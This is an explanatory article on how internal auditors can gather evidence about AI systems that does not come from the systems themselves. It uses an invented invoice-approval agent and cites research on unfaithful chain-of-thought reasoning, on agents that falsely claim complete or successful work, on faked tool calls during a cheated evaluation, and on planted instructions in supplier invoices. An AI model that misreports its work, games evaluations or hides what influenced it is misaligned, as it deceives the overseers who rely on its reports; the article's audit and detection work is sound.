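# Internal audit of AI systems: gathering evidence that does not come from the system itself

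## What internal audit is and what counts as evidence

Internal audit is the work of a unit inside an organisation, called the internal audit function, that gives the board independent assurance on governance, risk management and controls. A control is any action people take to limit a risk, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Assurance is a statement about how well such controls work, measured against criteria set beforehand. Internal auditors have long examined areas such as purchasing, payroll and computer security. Companies now let AI systems make some of the decisions in those areas, so auditors have to find out whether these systems do what management says they do.

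An auditor of a purchasing department can interview clerks, read delivery notes that a warehouse signed, and telephone a supplier. Auditing an AI system is harder, mainly because most of the material comes from the system itself: explanations of its decisions, a log of its actions, and charts that other software computed from that log. A mistake in the log can affect all of them. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence, meaning evidence whose content the audited system could neither write nor change.

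The idea of auditing algorithms from inside the company comes largely from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart, White and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a procedure for auditing a system at each stage of its development, before release. An internal audit function reports to the board and more often audits a system that is already running.

### The reporting line and the three lines

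Auditors find it hard to report bad news when they depend on the goodwill of the people they audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, addresses this in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025. Under the Standards, the head of internal audit (the "chief audit executive") reports directly to the board, which authorises that person's appointment and removal and can meet them without senior management present. For administrative matters, the chief audit executive often reports to a manager, ideally the chief executive.

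The IIA counts late delivery of requested information and restricted access to information or staff as interference. The chief audit executive must tell the board about incidents that may have impaired internal audit's independence. This matters early in an audit of an AI system, because if management refuses to release raw logs, the auditors have only the summaries that management chooses to give them.

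Many internal audit functions lack this arrangement. Dinheiro Vivo's *IA já é utilizada em 93,9% das funções de auditoria interna* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of 82 heads of internal audit in Portugal, conducted in August and September 2026. Only 43.9% of them reported functionally to the supervisory body and administratively to the chief executive. In 46.3% of the functions, nobody had information technology skills, which is a separate obstacle to auditing AI and probably harder to remove.

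The "three lines" model describes how internal audit relates to the other units that deal with risk. On 8 July 2026, the IIA replaced its older paper on the model with a version written mainly for boards, published in The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the three lines. Managers and operating staff form the first line, which runs the processes and owns the risks. Specialised risk functions form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which gives assurance and advice without taking management decisions.

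An AI system that does operational work belongs to the first line, and so does every report it writes about itself. A favourable report from the system has roughly the same standing as a department's favourable account of its own work, which is a claim that someone still has to test.

Internal audit is broader than model validation, though readers who know banking may confuse the two. Validators ask whether a model's design, data and performance suit its intended use. They usually sit in the second line, test a model before release and again at intervals, and advise management on whether to use it. Internal auditors check whether anyone validated the version now running, whether management acted on the validators' objections, and whether the controls around the model work. They need not repeat validation that was done well. Standard 9.5, which The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance*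 (2026) quotes, requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance and to consider relying on their work. But if the validators scored the model from its own logs, an auditor who relies on their score inherits the weakness of those logs.

An external audit firm gives investors an opinion on the company's financial statements, so an AI system concerns the firm mainly if it could cause a material error in the accounts. Internal auditors can also examine a system that leaves the accounts correct but pays suppliers late or exposes their bank details.

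It is hard to say how many internal audit functions audit AI, because the answer depends heavily on the question asked. ITmedia's *AIリスク監査の実施、わずか5.7％ 内部監査が追い付かない「もう一つのリスク」とは?* (2026) reports a Japanese survey that Abitus published in November 2026. In it, 5.7% of respondents had made AI risk a subject of internal audit and another 7.6% planned to do so within a year, though 56.3% expected AI to grow in importance as a risk over the next three years. Abitus sells courses in AI auditing, so it has some interest in a low number.

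AuditBoard's *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025) reported that 28% of 213 internal audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. According to the survey report, Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026* (2025), Panterra polled leaders in North America and Europe. The 28% figure measures confidence rather than practice, and a software vendor paid for the survey. In a trade article, *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, Loupe (2026) gives a far higher figure, reporting that 77% of functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. Including an assessment in a plan falls well short of finishing an audit, which may account for part of the gap.

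### A payables agent and its attestation

In an invented example, a company processes its supplier invoices with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order and the record of the goods' arrival, and then either approves the invoice for payment or holds it for a clerk. In one quarter it handles 48,000 invoices and holds 2,400, so the other 45,600 (95%) go forward on the agent's decision.

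At the end of each month, the agent also writes a "controls attestation", a one-page document for the finance director. It gives the numbers of invoices approved and held, and includes claims that every approved invoice matched a purchase order and a record of receipt, that every invoice that failed a check went to a clerk, and that the agent bypassed no control. Management files these attestations and offers them to internal audit as evidence that the controls work.

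In a survey of more than 370 senior audit leaders in North America, 65% named fabricated invoices or financial documents among the leading threats from AI-enabled fraud (IIA, 2026). An agent that approves invoices based on their text is an obvious target for this kind of fraud.

### Relevant, reliable, sufficient

Standard 14.1 contains the profession's tests of evidence. Auditors must gather information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient, and The IIA defines each word.

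Relevant information is consistent with the audit's objectives, falls within its scope and contributes to its results. The payables attestation is clearly relevant because it addresses exactly the controls the auditor wants to know about, which is part of why it is tempting to rely on.

Reliable information is factual and current. Under the standard, information is more reliable when the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, when other information corroborates it, and when it comes from a system with effective governance, risk management and control processes. With an AI system, information can appear to meet any of these conditions when it doesn't.

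An auditor with a login can download the attestation straight from the company's system, and The IIA lists direct extraction of data among the ways to gather information. This removes the chance that a manager edited the file before e-mailing it, but it doesn't make the content more reliable, because the agent wrote it. The guidance attached to the standard asks for a source independent of those responsible for the activity under review, and an agent that approves invoices is not independent of invoice approval.

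Comparing sources only helps when they could have disagreed. Suppose the auditor finds the same number of approvals, 45,600, in the attestations, the agent's log and the finance team's dashboard. The attestations and the dashboard both draw on the log. If the agent logged a delivery record that never existed, all three will reflect the false delivery, and comparing them won't reveal it.

The condition about effective controls is circular here, because the audit is meant to find out whether the controls over the agent work. The auditor can't assume that they do in order to trust the agent's records, but can begin with a smaller check that doesn't rely on anything the agent says. For example, the auditor can inspect the log store's access settings to establish whether the agent has permission to edit old entries.

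Sufficient information has to support the analysis and enable "a prudent, informed, and competent person" to repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. The three attestations are far from sufficient, because a second auditor could not use them to work out whether invoice number 31,207 deserved payment. That requires the invoice, the purchase order and the record of receipt. The standard applies to the auditor's procedure, so it can be met even though a language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Only the auditor's judgement of the decision the agent actually made has to be repeatable.

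Standard 14.1 also requires auditors who cannot obtain relevant evidence to determine whether to identify that as a finding. This matters for AI because a company that runs a payables agent and keeps no record of the agent's actions outside its reach may have a finding against it before anyone has tested an invoice.

### Outside documents that pass through the company

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies, and its vocabulary differs a little from the IIA's. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), "sufficiency" in these standards measures the quantity of evidence and "appropriateness" its quality, and appropriate evidence must be both relevant and reliable.

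Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, covers information that a company receives from outside and then gives to the auditor in electronic form, such as cash receipts, shipping documents or purchase orders. Such information looks external, but the company has handled it before the auditor sees it. The older rules did not specify what an auditor should do with it. The new paragraph applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025.

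PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives the paragraph's full text. When a company provides information as evidence, the auditor should understand where the company got it and how the company received, maintained and processed it, including any changes made before handing it over. The auditor should then test whether the company changed the information and evaluate the effect of any changes. Instead of testing the information itself, the auditor may test the company's controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it.

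Under the same statement, PCAOB will not treat the lack of separate testing as a violation if the auditor concludes that there is no more than a remote possibility that the information has changed in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit.

None of this binds internal auditors, and the SEC notes that the amendments do not address specific matters relating to AI. Even so, the reasoning applies well to internal audits of AI systems. In the invented company, a supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account and writes them into the payables database. An auditor who asks for "the invoices" may well receive an export of that database. If the agent misread an account number, the export contains the wrong number under the supplier's name, and nothing in the export reveals the error.

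An auditor following paragraph .10A would learn that the PDF is the original and the export a processed copy, then compare some exported records with PDFs from a mailbox that the agent cannot edit. The PCAOB's relief would seldom apply, because extraction is already a modification and the system that performs it is the one whose accuracy is in doubt.

### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything the audited system produces about itself, including logs that it writes or can alter. Vendor documents fit this definition only loosely, since people at another company write them, but they belong in the same discussion because they are the vendor's account of its own product. For each kind of evidence, the auditor needs to know who could have altered or invented it.

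| Kind | In the payables example | Who could have altered or invented it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | The reason for an approval, a confidence score, the monthly attestation | The agent, which generates the text; staff who write its instructions; a supplier whose invoice contains text aimed at the model |
| Logs | An entry recording that an invoice matched its purchase order | The agent, if it composes entries or may edit them; engineers who administer the log store |
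| Dashboards | The share of invoices held, on the finance director's screen | Anyone able to alter the log; analysts who define and filter the figures |
| Vendor documents | Accuracy figures, descriptions of safeguards | The vendor's staff |

When someone asks the agent why it approved an invoice, the model generates a new explanation in much the same way it generates any other text. Researchers have to measure how often such explanations match what really drove the decision. Auditors have worked with managers' signed attestations for decades, but they treat them as claims to test. An agent's attestation looks like a manager's but lacks the manager's accountability. A manager can lose a job over a false signature, and can tell the auditor which files they looked at before signing.

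Logs are more persuasive because they look mechanical, and some of them deserve the trust, depending on which component wrote the entry. If the agent queries the purchasing database and the database's own server records the query, that entry isn't a self-report, provided the agent can't edit it afterwards. If the agent itself writes that it checked the purchase order, the entry is a self-report, even though it has a timestamp. Both entries may be in the same file, so auditors need to grade records by who could have tampered with them undetected, not by file name.

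A dashboard reproduces any errors in the log it is built from. In the example, the share of invoices held is 2,400 out of 48,000, or 5%. An auditor who recomputes this from the log will get 5% again, which checks the arithmetic but not whether the log is right about the invoices. Dashboards can also add errors. An analyst may have sensible reasons for filtering out the invoices on which the agent crashed, but doing so removes the cases an auditor would most like to see.

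Vendor documents are the only kind that the agent plays no part in producing, at least if the vendor's staff wrote them without its help. However, the vendor has a commercial interest in the product, and its tests may have used a different version, different invoices and different instructions from the company's. The documents are still useful for establishing what the product is supposed to do, and therefore what would count as a failure.

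The other self-reports are also useful as a source of specific claims and of contradictions between them. Suppose that, according to the June attestation, every approved invoice matched a record of receipt, but the June log contains approvals with an empty receipt field. The auditor doesn't yet know which is wrong, but has a list of invoices to pull.

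## How far a system's account of itself can be trusted

A warehouse clerk may notice if the payables agent approves an invoice for goods that never came, but probably nobody will notice if one of the agent's checks stops working, and the monthly attestation will read the same as before. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found this kind of hidden failure in a system they had built. Their study is small, but it is unusually close to an internal audit because they had the system's description of itself, its users' opinions, its logs and its source code.

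### A companion agent that described its own memory

The system, Lita, was a companion agent, a chatbot that starts conversations and keeps up something like a relationship with its users. Nine of the researchers' colleagues used it on Slack for about a month in the spring of 2026. Lita had three layers of lasting memory: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits and interests, and first-person notes on Lita's own character and development.

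The software was supposed to accumulate the observations and the notes. When a new entry resembled an old one, the software was meant to merge them and raise a confidence score, which started at 0.3. It would then keep entries with high scores when the store filled up.

The audit begins by turning the agent's self-description into statements that people can test. In this study, another language model drafted seven statements from Lita's notes and one of the researchers revised them. An auditor who summarises an agent's account before testing it can distort the account. One statement, that Lita "feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone", condensed 33 notes about small changes into one sweeping claim.

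Next, the auditor decides which record would establish each claim and compares that record with what users believe. The auditor then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and must explain why any claim is unresolved, so that readers know whether nobody audited it or the records were inconclusive.

The layer of facts worked, but the other two never merged any entries. To decide whether two entries were alike, the code split each one at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which is written without spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as one long word and no pair could have three words in common. After 586 writes to these two layers, every confidence score was still 0.3.

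| Claim | Users' rating (share of the scale) | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Nobody audited this claim | Unresolved |
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Words about sound appear in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Lita remembered past talks | 66.7% | All 253 facts survived; the software retrieved 39 of them more than once | Supported |
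| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | No merging; the software discarded 73.6% of observations | Contradicted for the designed mechanism; unresolved for understanding by other routes |
| Lita changed through its conversations | 1 of 9 users agreed | No merging of the notes | Contradicted for the designed mechanism; unresolved for change by other routes |

Users rated both memory items at or above the midpoint, although only one of the two layers behind them worked as designed. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users notice when an agent recalls something, and sometimes when it forgets, but experience nothing when it discards an observation. Users could ask Lita to list what it remembered about them, but the list didn't show what the software had deleted. The researchers had checked the seven statements against a copy of the stored notes, but took another four months to discover that the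 merging had never run.

The 73.6% figure probably overstates the damage from the bug. The store had room for only 12 observations per user, so the software would have had to merge or drop many anyway. The bug mainly affected which ones survived. Because all the scores were equal, the software deleted the oldest entries first. It kept only 12 of its 61 observations about the most talkative participant.

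The researchers also could not determine how much a working merge would have helped. They replayed the log of Lita's notes and had another model judge which entries were alike. It merged 0.5% of the entries under a strict criterion and 25.5% under a looser one. Two people who applied the looser criterion to a sample of pairs agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. An auditor who discovers that a control never ran should expect similar difficulty estimating the effect of the failure.

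The study tested one system, running one model in one language. Its nine users, all colleagues of the people who built the system, are too few to say much about how users in general judge an agent's memory. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody could check whether the people whose observations disappeared gave lower ratings. Most sessions were short, which could explain why users doubted that the relationship had changed Lita.

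The finding about the merging is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on the number of users. The write logs came from Lita's own software, so they are self-reports in the sense used here, but the source code explains why the scores would stay at 0.3, as the logs show they did.

The invented payables agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it has a check for duplicate invoices that compares invoice numbers character by character, and suppliers' systems add a letter to the number whenever they resend an invoice. The check runs 48,000 times in the quarter and never finds a match. The attestation that the agent found no duplicates is accurate, but the finance director can't tell from it whether the company paid any invoice twice.

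### Reasoning that leaves out its causes

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because it comes before the decision. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in their models or datasets also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

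Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. They usually can't observe those factors directly, so they plant one. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very likely influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

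The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.

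Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method predicted it better than model size did. An auditor therefore can't apply a figure for one vendor's model to another's.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The payables agent's "reason for approval" in the database is part of its final output, so the auditor should also ask for the reasoning if the vendor makes it available. The exact percentages are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

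Exam questions with planted hints also differ greatly from work with invoices. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) covers unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. One sign is a model arguing for the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

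A chain of thought can still be useful if it is incomplete. Young credits Baker and colleagues with arguing that the text need not mirror a model's internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, disputes how people read the early experiments. It says that one much-cited paper from 2023 rejects a naive picture in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. Reasoning that doesn't fit this picture could still contain much of what led to the answer.

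Some invented numbers show how both sides can be right. Suppose that improper text in suppliers' invoices influenced 100 of 1,000 approvals. The reasoning mentions the text in 39 of those 100 cases, the rate for DeepSeek-R1, and wrongly mentions such text in 9 of the other 900. An auditor who pulls all 48 approvals with a mention will find a real problem in 39 of them, or 81%, which makes the check well worth the effort.

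The other 952 approvals contain no mention, and 61 of them (6.4%) are bad, compared with 10% before the auditor read anything, so the absence of a mention is only slightly reassuring. If the model acknowledged influences 89.9% of the time, like the best one in Young's experiment, only about 1.1% of the approvals without a mention would be bad. The company can't tell from the reasoning alone which acknowledgment rate applies to its own agent and invoices.

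Newer models will not necessarily be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability is lower than its predecessor's, which means roughly that its reasoning is less useful to others for detecting misbehaviour. The overview also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Reports of work that never happened

A system's claim that it did something is easier to test than its explanation of why it did it, because most actions leave a trace. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites that investigation as evidence that models claim actions they never took. It also reports that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders used in training, which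 had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Smyth and colleagues measured the problem in newer systems by asking agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files always fitted within the amount of text the model could process. They then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened. They were lenient, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. They also planted defects in the files to see whether skipping some of the reading mattered.

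| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In this experiment, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading, either because it falsely claimed a complete review or because it did not mention the unopened files. Even if every agent that opened all the files had claimed a complete review, 409 of the 775 claims of completeness (53%) would have been false.

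Among incomplete runs, 59.0% of those by Claude Opus 5 and 96.2% of those by GPT-5.6-luna had misleading reports. Within each of these two vendors' model families, the more capable models were about as likely to produce misleading reports as the less capable ones. Requiring the main agent to delegate work to other agents increased the number of files the agents opened, but most of the runs that remained incomplete still had misleading reports.

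These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made the collections large and deeply nested, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A program measured which files the agents had opened, but another language model classified the reports.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared them with the records of the preceding work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). An unsupported claim may still turn out to be true, so the share of reports with a definite falsehood is presumably lower. The distinction matters less to an auditor, who cannot use either kind of claim as evidence.

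In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The new code split its instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. As with Lita, the code existed but had no effect, and the agent's report described what the code was meant to do.

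False claims of success are less common when measured against everything an agent does, including its successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer they had succeeded. That is 36% of the failures but about 6% of all conversations. On a different set of tasks with older models, agents that recorded an explicit outcome claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

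False claims of success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but does not infer a cause from a single domain. If the effect is real, it would only partly protect the payables process, because a supplier will complain about an unpaid invoice but has much less reason to complain about one paid twice.

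An auditor who gives an agent's transcript to a second language model may not get a reliable judgment of whether the work was done. In Advani's tests, none of the five models scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mainly because a confident closing message misled them.

Yang and colleagues got much better results from GPT-6 Astra when they asked it to compare each claim with the work records and told it which kinds of error to look for. It scored about 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored with a one-line request. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a second model seems more useful for checking claims against records than for giving an overall impression.

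All these comparisons depend on accurate records. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Models trained to admit faults

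Developers have tried to make self-reports more honest through training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, the confession, when asked. The confession lists the instructions that the main answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the main answer's score. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to omit from the confession a violation that the main answer conceals.

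In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all the test answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, and not the share of violations that went unconfessed. Hypothetically, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of the answers, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed, and if it had broken them in half the answers, 8.8%. An auditor who receives such a figure from a vendor should also ask for the number of violations.

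The method worked in one demanding test, in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to score well on honesty. OpenAI was testing its own method, and it calls the work a proof of concept, with limited data and computation.

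According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the model was confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because it didn't realise that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but much less so for an auditor of accounts payable, where many errors are mistakes the system doesn't notice. For example, an agent that misreads a digit in a supplier's bank account number cannot report the error if it has not detected it.

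*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes a later project that trained agents to flag their own covert misbehaviour. Depending on the model, misbehaviour still succeeded undetected in 6% to 14% of test runs.

Training of this sort may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. Those reviews were tedious but possible, which may be why the earlier training didn't help much. This isn't direct evidence against confessions, since nobody asked the agents for one.

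### Using self-reports as leads

As a working rule, auditors may use a system's self-report to decide where to look and should give an admission of fault more weight than a reassurance, but they should never conclude from either alone that a control works.

An admission deserves more weight because it goes against the pressures that shape these reports. Lawyers reason similarly about people, who seldom admit to something damaging unless it is true. If an AI agent's training rewarded reports that sounded successful, an unprompted report of failure probably has some other cause, most likely a real failure. This fits the file reviews, in which the agents that admitted to skipping files missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group.

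An admission is weaker evidence when someone has asked for it. All the admissions that Yang and colleagues collected came after a user had challenged the agent, and language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. For 56 of the 395 claims that agents withdrew or corrected, the records were not enough to establish what had happened. If an auditor asks the payables agent whether it is really sure that it checked the delivery record, the agent may apologize even if it did check.

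If a model is trained to confess and the training rewards admissions, an admission no longer goes against any pressure on the model. Its value as evidence then depends on how often the model confesses to things it didn't do, so an auditor would want to know that rate. OpenAI counts such false confessions among the ways the method can fail.

A system that truthfully admits some errors usually also implies that the rest of its work was sound. Suppose the payables agent reports that it approved 37 invoices without a record of receipt. The auditor should pull all 37, and will probably find that most of them are real exceptions. But the report also implies that the other 45,563 approvals were in order, and it is no better evidence of that than the original attestation, so the auditor can't assume that there were only 37 exceptions.

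There is a serious case for relying on self-reports more than this. Researchers at Anthropic imagine a technique that reliably produces an honest version of a model, truthful to the best of its knowledge, which a developer could use to audit the original before release. No such technique exists yet, but of the methods they studied, the best were prompting the model to be honest and training it further on general examples that discourage deception. Lee and colleagues add that models may have information about their own behaviour that nobody can recover from their outputs. Self-reports can also cover all 48,000 invoices, while a person re-examining them by hand can manage perhaps a few hundred.

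The argument about coverage is a good reason to use self-reports to choose which invoices to examine, which the rule already allows. The argument from honesty is harder to apply, because honesty doesn't help with facts that the model doesn't have. Lita's language model had no part in comparing entries and would have needed the logs to learn that the comparison always failed. An honest version of it would have described its memory just as wrongly. A company that buys an agent from a vendor also often can't retrain the model, and an honest variant might not make the same decisions as the model that approved the invoices.

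The rule should probably not apply in one situation, when the company has compared a few hundred of its agent's confessions with independent evidence and knows how often they miss a real exception. An auditor could then reasonably use that error rate to interpret the other confessions, but would be relying on the comparison at least as much as on the confessions. The company would also have to repeat the comparison whenever the vendor changed the model.

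## Planning the audit: claims, sources and access

Planning starts with rewriting management's assurances as claims that a specific record could disprove. For example, the payables agent's monthly attestation that it bypassed no control can't be tested, because it doesn't specify which controls, payments or months it covers. For each claim, the auditor identifies the record and who holds it before requesting any evidence. If the auditor requests documents first, management sends what it has, and the audit tests only what those documents cover.

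### Five claims about the payables agent

In the invented company, the agent can read purchase orders but not edit them, warehouse staff scan deliveries, and clerks deal with held invoices in a ticketing system. A vendor runs the language model on its own servers and rents it to the company. Management has given the board five assurances about the agent.

| Management's assurance | What the auditor tests | Record that would settle it, and its holder | Does an outside record exist? |
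|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment matches an order and a receipt | Each supplier payment in the quarter has an order and a delivery scan that agree with it and predate it | Payment list (bank); orders (purchasing department); delivery scans (warehouse) | Yes |
| No payment bypasses the agent | Each supplier payment has an earlier approval made from the agent's account | Payment list (bank); approvals recorded by the database's own server (IT department) | Yes |
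| Held invoices reach a human | A named clerk opened each of the 2,400 held invoices and recorded a decision | Ticket history (ticketing supplier); clerks' logins (IT department) | Yes, if the agent can't use a clerk's account |
| The approved model version is the one running | Every request in the quarter went to the version that management approved | The version label that the vendor's server returns with each answer; nobody kept it | No: a finding |
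| Supplier text cannot change the outcome | The agent makes the same decision on an invoice with and without planted instructions | Results of a test on such pairs of invoices; nobody has run one | No: a finding |

The auditor starts from the bank's list to test the first two claims because a payment that never went through the agent won't appear in the agent's log. The totals don't have to agree, since one transfer can settle several invoices and the company will pay some of June's approvals in July. So the auditor has to match individual invoices, using the invoice numbers in the payment details.

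The third assurance is vague about what counts as "reaching" a human. A ticket can sit in a queue that nobody opens, so the test requires a clerk's decision. The test also depends on the agent's permissions, because if the agent can log in as a clerk, the ticket history may show a person making decisions that the agent made.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors check the model version by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in use (the numbers a model learned in training) with one of the weights that passed the safety evaluation. This test suits companies with their own models. A company that rents a model never sees its weights, so in this case it has only the version name that the agent writes in its own log. "Version" should also cover the agent's instructions and tools, because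 a change to either can alter its decisions as much as a new model can.

Logs of ordinary business cannot settle the fifth claim. If no supplier tried to manipulate the agent this quarter, the log will look the same whether or not the agent would have resisted. Someone has to test the agent with manipulative text, and a good result would support only a narrower claim about the kinds of text tested.

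Under Standard 14.1, the auditors can include both gaps in the audit report as findings before fieldwork begins. Management also gave the board two assurances without any way to know whether they were true. If the auditors later run the paired test and the agent passes, that will be better news about the agent, but management will still have given those assurances before anyone had checked them.

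### What the IIA's framework asks for

For ordinary companies, the main professional guide is The IIA's AI Auditing Framework, available in Portuguese as *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Auditors who follow it find out how the company uses AI, who can change the data, and how management tests a system before and after release. The framework also calls for reports on vendors' controls and for audit trails that let people trace what a system did.

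However, it doesn't specify who should write or hold the audit trail, so a log that the payables agent writes about itself would satisfy it. The framework's checklist has a column for items and another for their status or result, but none for the evidence behind the status, so an auditor could complete it entirely from interviews. Adding columns for the supporting record and who holds it would fix much of this.

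IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* as a recent addition. These are questionnaires on audit coverage, management's risk assessment and board governance. They should help auditors collect assurances to test, but the answers are still people's statements.

The framework's text also states that internal auditors will probably manage only limited assurance on AI, because the technology is complex and changes quickly. Limited assurance is a weaker conclusion based on fewer procedures or restricted evidence. The IIA's (2024) English web page about the framework instead emphasises reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. The payables table suggests that the achievable level of assurance can differ from claim to claim. Matching payments to orders and deliveries is familiar work with good records, and it isn't much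 harder when an AI agent made the approvals. Auditors can probably give limited assurance at best on the claim about supplier text.

### Finding the systems, credentials and tools

The table covers an agent that everyone knows about. To find AI systems that are less well known, The IIA recommends asking data scientists, IT managers and then other departments how they use AI, and compiling an inventory with management. Each entry should include the system's purpose, its users, the people who manage and oversee it, the tools involved and the risks. *AI Is Here*, a guide from the advisory firm Weaver, adds purchased software that contains AI, such as personnel and marketing systems.

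Interviews miss whatever people have forgotten or would rather not mention, so the auditor can compare the inventory with records that other departments keep for other purposes. Contracts, invoices and company card statements show which AI vendors the company pays. The identity system, which controls logins, lists the accounts and access keys that IT has issued to software. Every AI vendor or software account without an inventory entry needs an explanation. Neither source will show that an employee is pasting invoices into a free chatbot through a personal account, though network records might.

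For an agent, the inventory should list each credential and tool, because these determine what it can do. Suppose the payables agent's entry lists one account, which can approve and hold invoices, but the identity records show a second, left over from a pilot, which can change suppliers' bank details. Management didn't know about the second account when it described the agent. The plan now needs a sixth claim, that nobody used that account to redirect a payment. The original five tests might have missed this, since a payment can match its order and delivery and still go to the wrong bank account.

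### The audit period and how often to repeat the work

If the vendor replaced the model in the sixth week of the quarter, two systems handled the 48,000 invoices, and good results from the first would be weak evidence about the second. The auditor should obtain the dates of all changes to the system before setting the audit period, then divide the quarter where necessary. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a change in any given quarter is quite likely unless the contract fixes the version.

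The period must also be one for which records survive. In an illustrative finding from the same paper, a routine retention rule deleted incident logs before investigators could use them. As soon as planning starts, auditors should ask record holders to suspend deletion, even before deciding which records to request.

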